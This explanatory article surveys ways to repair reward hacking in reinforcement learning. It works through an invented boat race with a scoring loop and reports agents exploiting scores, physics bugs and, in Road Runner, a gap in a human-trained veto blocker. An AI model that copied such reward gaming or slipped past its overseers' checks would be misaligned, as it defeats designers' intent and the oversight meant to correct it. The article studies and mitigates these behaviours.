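Noise, coarse controls and randomised physics leave the scoring rule in place, so an agent in CoastRunners could still earn more by circling than by racing. A developer can instead change the reward so that the exploit earns less than intended play, or change the game so that the exploit no longer works. These repairs can be very effective against the exploit they target, but someone has to notice it first, and agents have sometimes switched to another. A repair also doesn't teach the agent the intended behaviour, which may be much harder to learn.

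### A race with a profitable loop

An invented boat race shows what each kind of repair has to achieve. The boat can circle in a lagoon indefinitely, earning 30 points from targets every 10 steps, or it can race to the finish, which takes 200 steps, earns 1,000 points and ends the episode. The agent discounts rewards by a factor of γ = 0.99 per step, so it multiplies a reward *n* steps away by 0.99^n.

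Circling forever is then worth

30 × (0.99^10 + 0.99^20 + 0.99^30 + …) = 30 × 0.99^10 / (1 − 0.99^10) ≈ 284

and finishing is worth

1,000 × 0.99^200 ≈ 134

The agent therefore circles, because the finish is so far away that it loses 87 percent of its value, while the first 30 points lose less than 10 percent.

| Repair | Value of circling | Value of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 284 | 134 |
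| The finish pays 2,500 points | 284 | 335 |
| The targets pay only once | 27 | 134 |
| The race stops after 200 steps | 246 | 134 |
| Each lap of the lagoon costs 16 points | 132 | 134 |

A larger finish reward works once it exceeds about 2,118 points. A reward of 2,500 leaves only a small margin. An agent that is still learning to steer might need 220 steps, and the finish would then be worth only 274, less than the lagoon. The agent also has to reach the finish at least once before the reward can affect what it learns, whereas it can find the targets within ten steps.

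The break-even prize also depends on the discount. With γ = 0.999 it rises to about 3,644 points, because the agent values the lagoon's distant rewards more. With γ = 0.95 it rises to about 1.28 million, because the agent hardly values anything 200 steps away. A developer who adjusts the discount to speed up training could therefore bring back an exploit that the larger prize had removed.

If each target gives points only once, the agent can score from just one lap of the lagoon, worth 27 points. It would still score highest, about 148, by taking that lap and then racing, but this detour is harmless. The developer doesn't have to balance one reward against another, but does need a reliable way to tell whether a target has already given points.

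The time limit fails to stop the discounting agent from circling. It has to leave the boat 200 steps to finish, and 200 steps of circling are still worth 246 to that agent, compared with 134 for finishing. To push circling below 134, the race would have to stop in under 70 steps, when nobody could have finished. In undiscounted points, 200 steps of circling earn only 600, compared with 1,000 for finishing, so a developer who checked the game's score would wrongly conclude that the limit had fixed the problem. An agent that did not discount would exploit a looser limit. If the race stopped after 330 steps, it would circle for 130 steps and then race, for 1,390 points.

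A penalty of 16 points per lap is just enough to remove the advantage of circling over finishing. A penalty on every time step would not require anyone to detect laps, but it would have to exceed 11.3 points per step, nearly four times what the agent gets from the targets. It would have to be this large because finishing saves the agent only steps that are at least 200 steps away, which have little weight in its return. Circling and finishing would then both be worth about −835 points, while an agent that could end the episode by wrecking its boat on the first step would lose only about 11 points, so it would learn to do that.

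Penalties can also be too large. Suppose that scraping along a wall halfway through the race saves five steps, which raises the value of finishing from 134 to 141. A penalty of 19 points cancels that gain. A penalty of 1,000 points would also stop deliberate scraping, but an agent with a 5 percent chance of touching the wall by accident would be willing to finish up to 14 steps later to avoid the risk.

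### Bonuses that cannot create a loop

The lagoon's targets resemble reward shaping, because they reward something that is supposed to accompany progress. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a way to write such bonuses so that they never make a loop attractive. Osei (2026) summarises their result in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*.

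The developer gives every state *s* a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from *s* to *s′*, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the potential is 0 at one buoy and 100 at the next, one step away. Moving forward earns the agent 0.99 × 100 − 0 = 99 points. Moving back one step later loses it 100 points, which discounting reduces to 99, so the round trip has a net reward of zero. If the developer had instead given 99 points for reaching the second buoy and deducted nothing for moving back, the agent could have collected them on every trip.

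The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In an endless episode, γⁿ shrinks to zero and removes the last term. In an episode that ends, the developer has to set the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so it cannot change which policy is best.

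If the developer forgets to set the final potential to zero, the guarantee fails, and the agent can gain by ending the episode in a state with a high potential.

This result also explains why potential-based shaping cannot repair a score that rewards the wrong behaviour. If the starting state of the race has a potential of 50, shaping lowers the value of circling from 284 to 234 and the value of finishing from 134 to 84, so the gap is still 150 points. Shaping might help the agent discover the finish sooner, but a fully trained agent would still go back to circling in the lagoon. Any bonus that made it race would have to depart from the potential-based formula and so change the goal.

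### Why safe proxies are rare

Training on a simple proxy reward could do no harm if the proxy never ranked a worse policy above a better one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call such proxies unhackable and show in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that they are rare.

In one example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but safe. The robot might neglect the kitchen, but the proxy never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic wrongly ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

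Ignoring differences in importance can be safe or unsafe too. A proxy that gives one point per room is unhackable if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen even though they are worth less.

Even the safe proxies in this example are safe only when the robot must choose between cleaning a room and not cleaning it. If it can also toss a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, the proxy that ignores the kitchen ranks the coin toss above cleaning the kitchen, which is the better policy. That proxy gives the coin toss half a point on average and cleaning the kitchen nothing, while the true reward is half a point on average for the coin toss and one point for cleaning the kitchen.

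Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens whenever an agent can choose its action probabilities freely, unless the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

A simple version of the argument uses mixtures of policies. Suppose the two rewards agree on the best and the worst policy. An agent that plays the best one with probability λ and the worst one otherwise is then a fraction λ of the way from worst to best on both rewards. If a third policy is 60 percent of the way on the proxy but only 40 percent on the true reward, a mixture with λ = 0.5 is worse than it on the proxy and better on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the two incorrectly. To rule this out, every policy must be the same fraction of the way from worst to best on both rewards. Skalse and colleagues use a different argument to extend the result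 to policies that depend only on the current state.

Considering only policies that are close to the best, or that act almost without randomness, does not help. But if the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, at least one safe proxy always exists that differs meaningfully from the true reward. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers should prevent hacking by restricting the agent's choice of policies or limiting how hard it optimises, rather than relying on the reward alone.

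However, they acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, because it also counts policies that do badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, even when those policies are too complicated for training ever to find.

A repair can therefore be useful even if the proxy remains hackable. With a finish reward of 2,500, the proxy in the invented race is still hackable because circling scores higher (284) than finishing in 220 steps (274). But the best policy is now the intended one, so the repair works if training finds that policy.

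### StarCraft: paying for the same damage twice

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit. According to Dharna and colleagues, its designers rewarded the agents for the hit points and shield points the enemy lost. Units of the game's Protoss faction regain their shields over time. The agents let these units recover and then damaged them again instead of destroying them.

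This bonus broke the rule for potential-based shaping because it rewarded the agents whenever a shield went down but did not penalise them when it came back up. If the designers had used the negative of the enemy's remaining health and shields as the potential, each recovery would have subtracted about as much reward as the next attack added. Dharna and colleagues say the exploit was later patched but do not explain how.

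Agents in the same benchmark also got StarCraft's built-in AI to fight for them by leaving their area of control. Dharna and colleagues say this happened after the patch, but Jakob Foerster, who worked on the benchmark, recalls it from the first experiments, which used no reward shaping, so it is unclear which exploit came first.

If Foerster is right, there was no faulty bonus to correct. The agents presumably earned their reward for winning, and the built-in AI won. The rising reward looked like normal progress until the researchers watched the agents play. They fixed the problem by changing the game's boundary logic. Dharna and colleagues mention no further exploit in this benchmark.

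### Hide-and-seek: one repair, then two more bugs

The hide-and-seek simulation that led to box surfing had an earlier problem. Its playing area originally had no edges, and the hiders got a head start. They learned to grab a movable wall and run away with it forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers, so they always won.

The researchers put walls around the playing area and changed the reward to penalise agents more the further they went outside it. Dharna and colleagues suspect the penalty was a backup in case agents got through the walls.

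The repair worked, and for a while the agents competed as the researchers had hoped. The hiders barricaded themselves in rooms with blocks, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. Later, both sides found faults in the physics. The seekers moved a box next to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and the seekers could no longer use it.

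Dharna and colleagues do not describe a fix for either bug. Changing the reward would be awkward, because the seekers were finding the hiders and the hiders were staying hidden, just as the researchers wanted. Stopping agents from pushing themselves while off the ground would be a more direct fix for surfing.

This sequence of exploits is expected because an agent learns whatever earns the most reward, and a less rewarding exploit can stay hidden until someone removes the first one. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), which trains agents to look for exploits in the ice hockey game NHL 26, likewise reports that ordinary training keeps finding the same dominant strategies until developers improve the goalie. The paper also notes that exploits are hard to define before anyone has seen them, which limits how many a developer can rule out in the original reward.

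### Pokémon: when is something new?

In Pokémon Red, an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it reaches a milestone in the game, such as winning a badge. The programmer Peter Whidden therefore rewarded his agent for reaching unfamiliar screens. His program stored shrunken copies of earlier screens and gave a reward only if a new screen differed enough from all of them.

The agent quickly learned to leave the first room. Then it stopped in an area of the starting town with moving water, flowers and characters. Their animations kept producing combinations that the program counted as new, so staying there earned reward more reliably than walking to the next town.

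Whidden changed only the reward. He raised the threshold for how different a screen had to be to earn it, and the agent then explored the rest of the map.

His original reward was already a version of the one-time target, since each screen was supposed to give a reward only once. It failed because the program counted two pictures of the same place as different. A higher threshold fixes this, but if it were too high, the program would presumably also ignore small changes that matter. As another remedy, Dharna and colleagues consider telling the agent only that flowers are present instead of showing it every pixel. They caution that it might then look for endless novelty in this simpler description.

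### NetHack: a prize nobody reaches

Dharna and colleagues propose no fix for the NetHack agents that stayed on the early levels of the dungeon and killed monsters. A larger reward for winning the game would probably have no effect, because agents almost never win. Potential-based shaping could reward the agent for reaching each new level and penalise it for going back up, but it would leave the game's scoring unchanged. If killing monsters near the surface earns a higher score than a dangerous descent, staying there is still the best policy.

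A developer could stop rewarding the agent for killing monsters after a certain number of kills, or reduce the reward on early levels. But players need to fight to become strong enough to go deeper, so a cap that is too low could leave the agent without a skill the intended objective requires.

### Stopping the episode

Developers can keep the points unchanged and end the episode when the agent does something suspicious. This removes the incentive to use an exploit because the agent loses everything it could have earned afterwards.

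Mhammedi and Cohan used this method in Montezuma's Revenge. If the player carries a key while jumping from a rope onto a particular platform with a rolling skull, the game removes the key and awards points, although no door has opened. Another key appears in the first room after a while, so the player can repeat the trick indefinitely. Their program checks the picture for signs of the bug. If the player scores while those signs are present, the program marks that copy of the game as dead, and the search continues elsewhere. This blocks the known bug precisely, but it doesn't help if the same fault can be triggered somewhere the program doesn't check.

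A more general rule ends any game in which the agent has made no progress for a long time. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* introduced such a limit mainly because some games froze permanently. Unlike the detector in Montezuma's Revenge, this rule doesn't require anyone to know how the game got stuck. But it would not end the lagoon loop if new points counted as progress.

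Some standard training environments already contain such a rule. Simulated walking robots usually have to start again if their upper body drops below a certain height. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Batra and colleagues removed this rule while searching for as many different ways of walking as possible. The robot immediately fell over and learned to slide along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. The height rule blocks this behaviour for developers who want upright walking, but it also excluded solutions that were valid for Batra and colleagues, who wanted variety.

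### Removing the exploit is not enough

An agent may fail to learn the intended behaviour even after the exploit is gone. In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to her joey while monkeys throw coconuts at her. She can punch the monkeys for points. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) found in *HackAtari* that fighting monkeys scored 4.5 times as high as pursuing the goal in the game's manual, so agents learned to fight.

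*HackAtari* is a tool that changes Atari games by overwriting values in their memory. Delfosse and colleagues used it to remove the monkeys and the coconuts, which eliminated both the exploit and the danger. They then trained agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, for 10 million frames, and averaged the results of three runs.

| Player | Trained on | Tested on | Average score |
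|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Original game | Original game | 1,838 |
| PPO | Original game | No monkeys or coconuts | 0 |
| PPO | No monkeys or coconuts | No monkeys or coconuts | 0 |
| Human | Original game | Original game | 2,344 |
| Human | Original game | No monkeys or coconuts | 12,200 |

The easier game helped the people a great deal, because they already knew they were supposed to reach the joey. The agents scored nothing, even when they trained on the easier game. Without monkeys, they had no source of points near the start, and they apparently never reached the joey often enough to learn from it.

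Delfosse and colleagues then also started each episode on a randomly chosen floor. In some episodes the joey was only a short climb away, and the agents learned to reach it. The lower floors presumably became easier to learn once the agents could finish from the higher ones.

These changes alone would not necessarily improve play in the ordinary game. If the monkeys returned with their points unchanged, fighting would again earn more points than climbing, and further training could restore the exploit. A lasting repair would also have to change the scoring. Delfosse and colleagues report reproducing an earlier result in which agents received a reward for progress towards the joey. That reward makes the goal easier to find and, if large enough, worth more than fighting.

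### How a new goal can open a new exploit

Replacing the reward altogether gives the agent a new proxy with its own weaknesses. Pan and colleagues designed a "pacifist" reward for the Atari game Riverraid, in which the player flies a plane over a river and normally earns points by destroying enemies. Their version rewarded the agent for staying alive as long and shooting as little as possible. They treated the game's ordinary score as the true reward.

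This mostly worked better than one might expect. Agents with larger networks steered more skilfully, shot less and survived much longer. They also passed more checkpoints, which earned them points in the ordinary game, so the two rewards rose together.

Some agents, however, found a bug that stops the plane at the beginning of the level while the game keeps running. A stationary plane cannot crash into anything and has no need to shoot, so these agents received a high pacifist reward. The bug existed before the goal was changed, but the original score would have given agents little reason to use it, because a stationary plane reaches neither enemies nor checkpoints.

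*Learning Skills to Navigate without a Master* (2021) used a similar reward in the same game, with −1 for a crash and 0 at every other step. It also removed the controls that slow the plane, leaving six of the original 18 actions, so the agent cannot avoid obstacles simply by flying slowly. This restriction might not prevent the bug, since Pan and colleagues do not explain what triggers it.

Changing the reward can also lead an agent to a loophole that already existed. This happened with the NetHack agent that hallucinated the Oracle. Its reward came from Motif, a method that turns a language model's judgements of what looks like progress in NetHack into a reward. The loophole was in the environment's test for reaching the Oracle, not in the language model's judgements.

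Earlier agents never found the trick in the same test. The researchers suggest that the extra reward helped their agents explore more thoroughly and reach rarer parts of the game. A reward that improves exploration can therefore expose mistakes that weaker agents could not find. Language models can also write harmless rewards. Delfosse and colleagues used one to write a reward for rescuing divers in the submarine game Seaquest, and the agents learned from it.

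Pan and colleagues' broader results suggest which kinds of mistakes developers should worry about most. They tested nine faulty rewards while making the agents' networks larger:

- Four contained the right considerations but gave one of them too little weight. One of the four caused the true reward to fall.
- Four measured the wrong quantity, such as average speed instead of journey time, or left something out. Three of these caused the true reward to fall.
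- One monitored only part of the road network, and it also caused the true reward to fall.

These numbers are too small for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that a slightly misjudged penalty may do less harm than a penalty on the wrong thing. A slightly misjudged penalty can still do harm after longer training. In another Riverraid experiment, the true reward favoured long survival and smooth movement, while the proxy penalised jerky movement too little. The true reward increased at first, then fell as training continued, so a developer who stopped early would have thought the penalty was large enough.

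### A penalty tested in a cleaning game

Osei tried to measure what a penalty achieves in a simple cleaning game, played on a five-by-five grid with four pieces of dirt and one bin. The agent could carry dirt to the bin one piece at a time, or cover it with a rug. A sensor counted every empty or covered cell as clean. The proxy reward came from the sensor, while the true reward counted only dirt delivered to the bin.

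Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt, and the other delivered it. Their average sensor readings were almost identical, at 24.0 and 23.9, but the first policy delivered nothing and the second delivered an average of 3.6 pieces. The proxy therefore gave no additional reward for the extra work of delivering dirt.

A deep Q-network then trained on the proxy alone. A second agent also received a penalty of two points whenever it covered dirt, and another if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended after 40 steps. Because delivering dirt to the bin takes several correct actions in a row, Osei gave this agent 20 recorded episodes of proper cleaning, which made up half the examples in each training batch. Both agents received potential-based shaping to guide them towards the dirt and the bin.

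| | Proxy reward only | Penalties and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes | 500 | 800 |
| Final sensor reading | 23 | 23 |
| Pieces covered | 2 | 0 |
| Pieces delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |

The second agent stopped using the rug because covering a piece of dirt raised the proxy by one point but brought a two-point penalty.

Osei also proves that in this game

increase in proxy reward = pieces delivered + penalised acts

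Any dirt the sensor no longer sees must be under a rug, in the bin or in the agent's hands. The penalties therefore exactly match the gap between the proxy and the true reward, even though the agent never observes the true reward. If a developer stopped the agent from committing more than *K* penalised acts, its deliveries could fall short of the proxy by at most *K*. Osei did not test such a limit. This match holds only because the game offers exactly two ways to cheat and Osei penalised both. In a larger game, a developer could not be sure of having listed every way to cheat.

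Some of Osei's reported results are inconsistent. Osei says the second agent abandoned no dirt, but its total of penalised acts was one. Since it never used the rug, it must have ended the episode still carrying a piece. Osei also reports that the sensor reading rose by two for the first agent and by three for the second. These figures cannot both be right if the agents started from the same layout and both finished at 23.

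Discounting may explain the abandoned piece. The agent gained its point as soon as it picked up the dirt, but the penalty for not delivering it came only at the end. With the study's discount of 0.95, a two-point penalty that is 14 or more steps away counts for less than one point. The agent could therefore gain more than it lost by picking up dirt early and never delivering it. Osei instead attributes the undelivered dirt to inefficient movement near the edges of the grid, which could also have contributed.

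The comparison covers one layout and one final episode per agent. It also can't separate the effects of the penalties and the demonstrations, because Osei did not train an agent with only one of them. In an earlier version of the method, newer experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in memory, and the agent's deliveries then fell back towards those of the agent trained on the proxy alone. The penalties could cancel the gain from covering dirt, but the agent seems to have needed the demonstrations of honest play to learn what to do instead.

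## Can human examples or vetoes keep an agent away from an exploit?

Osei used demonstrations alongside penalties, but human examples can also be a defence without penalties. If people rarely use an exploit, an agent that must stay close to human play will rarely use it either, even if nobody knows the exploit exists. But an agent that only copies people will play no better than they do, so researchers have looked for ways to allow limited departures from human play.

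### Choosing among the better examples

The simplest way to copy people is *behavioural cloning*, in which a neural network ignores the score and learns to predict what a person would do in each situation. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, a compromise between imitation and maximising the score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as picking at random from the top few percent of some distribution of actions, such as the actions people are likely to take.

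A developer could rank recorded human episodes by proxy reward, keep the top fraction *q*, and have the agent imitate one of these, chosen at random. If *q* is 1, this is plain imitation. As *q* approaches zero, the agent copies only the highest-scoring episode.

Let D(a) be the share of demonstrations that contain some behaviour *a*, and Q(a) the share of the quantilizer's episodes that contain it. Out of N demonstrations, D(a)N contain the behaviour and qN survive the cut. At worst, every demonstration with the behaviour survives, so

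Q(a) ≤ D(a)N / qN = D(a) / q

No behaviour can become more than 1/q times as frequent as it was in the demonstrations. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 demonstrations use a trick that inflates the score:

| *q* | Demonstrations kept | Largest possible share of play that uses the trick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 20% |
| 0.02 | 20 | 100% |

At *q* = 0.02, the bound gives no protection. A developer who doesn't know about the trick can't know how often people use it, so they can't tell which values of *q* are safe.

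The same bound limits the harm. If each use of the trick reduces true reward by 1,000 points, the demonstrations lose 20 points on average, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 loses at most 200. The quantilizer is certain to beat plain imitation if the top tenth of the demonstrations score more than 180 points above the average. According to MIRI, no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better. This is because each behaviour has a maximum frequency of D(a)/q, so the agent gets the most proxy reward by using the highest-scoring behaviour as often as allowed, then the next highest, and so on.

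A quantilizer chooses its behaviour at random but doesn't disturb how the agent carries it out. It attempts an exploit in fewer episodes, whereas under control noise an agent can still try in every episode but fails in some of them. A quantilizer should therefore help against exploits that tolerate errors, such as circling in the CoastRunners lagoon, and it doesn't make ordinary steering harder.

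Acting at random some of the time does not reliably keep an agent away from an exploit. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives an example in which one action leads to a place with a correctly reported reward of nearly 1. Every other action leads to a place where the reported reward is 1 because of a fault, but the true reward is 0. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action and occasionally a random one spends almost all its time at the fault, because most random actions lead there too. An agent that chooses at random between the two high-reward places goes to the one with the accurate reward half the time.

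It also matters whether the agent chooses whole episodes or single moves. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. For example, suppose a trick takes three unusual moves, and people make each one independently one time in ten, so they complete the trick in 0.1 percent of attempts. A quantilizer that applies q = 0.1 to each move separately could make all three moves every time, a thousand times as often as people do. If it chose among whole episodes instead, the trick would appear in at most 1 percent of them.

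### Three games with altered rewards

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on three games in which the proxy reward differed from the true reward.

| Game | Proxy reward | True reward | What the reward-maximising agent did | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is at each step | Reaching the finish in as few steps as possible | Stayed on the right-hand hill and did not finish | 901 |
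| Hopper, a simulated jumping robot | Average forward lean | Length of the episode plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | The game's score | The score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball | 380 |

The pinball trick was already known. The player traps the ball between the two upper-right bumpers and keeps nudging the table, so the ball bounces there indefinitely and scores points. Carey supposed that the designer wanted a high score without this trick.

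The imitator and the quantilizers learned by behavioural cloning, but the quantilizers trained on only the top-scoring demonstrations. The results cover values of *q* from 0.5 down to 0.01, with five training runs each.

All three reward-maximising agents had a high proxy reward and a low true reward, and the quantilizers beat them on true reward in every game. In Hopper, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also did much better than the plain imitator, but those with a larger *q* were not substantially better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too broad, since imitation was one of the baselines.

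These results are also the opposite of what the theory predicts. Carey treats the true reward as the proxy reward plus a hidden part that the designer left out. The guarantee requires an upper limit on the hidden part. Video Pinball meets this condition because its hidden part is only ever a penalty, but Mountain Car and Hopper do not.

Without such a limit, hidden gains in some demonstrations can offset hidden losses in others when they are averaged. Suppose half the demonstrations lose 1,000 hidden points and the other half gain 1,000, so the average loss is zero. If the losing half has the higher proxy reward, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 copies only that half and loses 1,000 hidden points every time. Carey proves that if the hidden part could be anything, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

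Quantilizers disappointed in the one game where the guarantee applied, apparently because they learned too little from the demonstrations. The proof assumes an agent that reproduces the top demonstrations exactly, but a real network has to learn from a sample. With *q* = 0.01, that sample is about 38 episodes in Hopper but only four in Video Pinball. The pinball quantilizers' proxy reward did not clearly rise as *q* fell, which suggests they did not learn what made the better demonstrations better. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a quantilizer that plays pinball well would avoid the trick.

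The proxy may explain the good result in Hopper. Among the human players, leaning forward was correlated with good performance, so selecting the episodes with the most lean also selected good ones.

Researchers now use a similar hedge in other systems. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies robot models that propose many candidate actions and execute the one with the highest predicted score. With more candidates, the top score is more likely to be an overestimate. Spreading the choice over several high-scoring candidates modestly reduced reward hacking when there were 75 to choose from.

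### Vetoes in Road Runner

In the Atari game Road Runner, the agent controls a bird chased by a coyote and earns points by eating seed and knocking the coyote out. Agents learn to die on purpose at exactly the right time to repeat part of the first level. They earn more there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master.

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent this with human vetoes, treating every death on the first level as forbidden. For four and a half hours, a person watched each frame of a slowed-down game and stopped any action that was about to cause a death. The game executed a safe action instead, and the agent received a penalty. A neural network, the *blocker*, then learned to imitate these vetoes and took over for the rest of training.

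The agent died very rarely at first. After 16 million frames, however, it found a way to die in a situation that looked unlike the blocker's training examples, and its death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Random exploration led to a death that the blocker missed, and the extra points reinforced it, so the agent did not have to understand the blocker.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the blocker's 20,000 training frames, and trained it again:

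| Oversight | Average deaths per 10,000 frames |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| First blocker | 20 |
| Corrected blocker | 1 |

The corrected blocker was far better, but these averages don't separate deliberate deaths from accidents. With longer training, the agent could also find any remaining gap in what the blocker recognises.

Blockers worked perfectly on two simpler tasks, keeping the agent's paddle away from the bottom of the screen in Pong and preventing the agent from shooting its own barriers in Space Invaders. The Pong blocker even stopped an agent that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

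Saunders and colleagues also tested the penalty without the veto. These agents never entirely stopped taking forbidden actions, even though the penalty in Pong and Road Runner was larger than anything they could gain. In Pong, the agent seemed to forget how bad the forbidden zone was and had to re-enter it to relearn this. A veto prevents such relapses only while the blocker stays in place.

The main cost is human time, which is

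time per observation × observations per forbidden act × number of forbidden acts needed

For Pong, collecting 120 examples of the forbidden act took about 4.4 hours, at 0.8 seconds per observation and 166 observations per example. If the agent had attempted the act only once in 100,000 observations, it would have taken 111 days. Exploits that appear late in training take especially long to catch. At 0.8 seconds per frame, someone would have had to watch the Road Runner agent for about 148 days to see it discover the second way of dying.

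Vetoes also work better against acts that a person can prevent at the last moment, and Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose acts of this kind. In the CoastRunners lagoon, no single turn of the wheel is obviously wrong. A person might veto the third lap, but a blocker that uses only the current picture and action could have trouble telling it from the first.

### Penalising departures from ordinary play

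A blocker needs examples of what the agent must not do. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a method that needs only a *reference policy*, one that behaves in an ordinary way, such as a model of human driving. The agent maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy.

They start from a new definition of reward hacking. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the reference policy meets. Reward hacking occurs if training on such a proxy produces an agent with a lower true reward than the reference policy. In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, which opens with the boat race, Laidlaw (2025) suggests that the reference policy may represent the behaviour that designers had in mind when they wrote the reward. This fits CoastRunners, where the score presumably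 reflects progress round the course when people are trying to win.

The agent maximises

J(π) − λ√χ²

Here J(π) is the average proxy reward of policy π, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The χ² (chi-squared) term compares how often the agent and the reference policy take each action in each situation. It is the ratio of the agent's frequency to the reference policy's, averaged over the agent's play, minus one. An agent that plays exactly like the reference policy has a χ² of zero.

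The penalty grows quickly for unusual behaviour. If an agent spent all its time on something that takes up 2 percent of the reference policy's play, √χ² would be 7. At 0.01 percent, √χ² would be about 100, and if the reference policy never did it, the penalty would be infinite.

According to the theory, λ should be σ√(1 − r²), where *r* is the correlation between proxy and true reward in the reference policy's play, and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward in that play. With r = 0.6, for example, λ is 0.8σ. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the agent's proxy reward minus this penalty exceeds the reference policy's proxy reward, the agent's true reward is also higher than the reference policy's. The proof assumes that the agent does only things the reference policy sometimes does.

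Chatbot developers already use a simpler penalty that compares only the probabilities of actions. This can miss small changes that add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, because the proxy reward counted the cost of insulin. The two policies' actions were similar, but the patient's blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range. A penalty based on the situations an agent reaches would detect this difference.

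Laidlaw and colleagues compared both kinds of penalty in four simulations and in chatbot training. The table gives the median true reward over five runs with the χ² form of each penalty at its best strength. Higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Reference policy | Trained on proxy alone | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
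|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic rules | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot replies | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as penalty on actions | Not tested |

Training on the proxy alone did worse than the reference policy in every task. The penalty on situations and actions beat the reference policy in all four simulations, while the penalty on actions alone did not beat it in the pandemic and glucose tasks. The grid task is the closest to a game. Its proxy rewards a robot for standing in a sprinkler, from which every tomato appears watered.

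These results are probably better than a developer could expect in practice. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out that choosing the best penalty strength required knowing the true reward, which a developer doesn't know. They also found that the agents still reached some situations that the reference policy never visits, where the penalty should have been infinite. The neural network that estimates visit frequencies had not trained long enough to be accurate, and training it more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits.

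Liu and colleagues propose training the agent for the worst true reward consistent with an assumed correlation. Their agents did better in the worst case and remained competitive on the actual true reward. But a developer still has to choose the correlation, and the values Liu and colleagues chose ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 depending on the task.

### What staying close to people costs

A quantilizer that copies faithfully can beat the average demonstration but not the best one. A penalty for departing from a reference policy is less strict, but how much improvement it allows depends on the task. In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, penalised agents achieved about 85 percent of the available improvement in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11 percent in the pandemic task, with the available improvement estimated roughly by training on the true reward. Good pandemic rules may have been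 too different from the reference policy.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) addresses the case where no good reference policy is available. Its method shows a judge one episode from the agent and one from a mediocre reference policy, and asks which is better. A neural network uses the answers to correct the proxy reward, mainly by lowering it where it rewarded behaviour the judge disliked. The agent then trains on the corrected reward, and the process repeats. The reference policy serves only as a contrast, so the agent can outperform it. The method matched or beat the alternatives tested on a set of reward-hacking tasks. However, a formula supplied the judgements in these experiments, so they don't show how well the method works when human judges overlook an exploit.

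Who provides the demonstrations also matters. Demonstrations from speedrunners would contain many glitches, and an agent that stayed close to them would use glitches too. Recordings of beginners would probably contain fewer, but would also limit the agent to a beginner's level of play.

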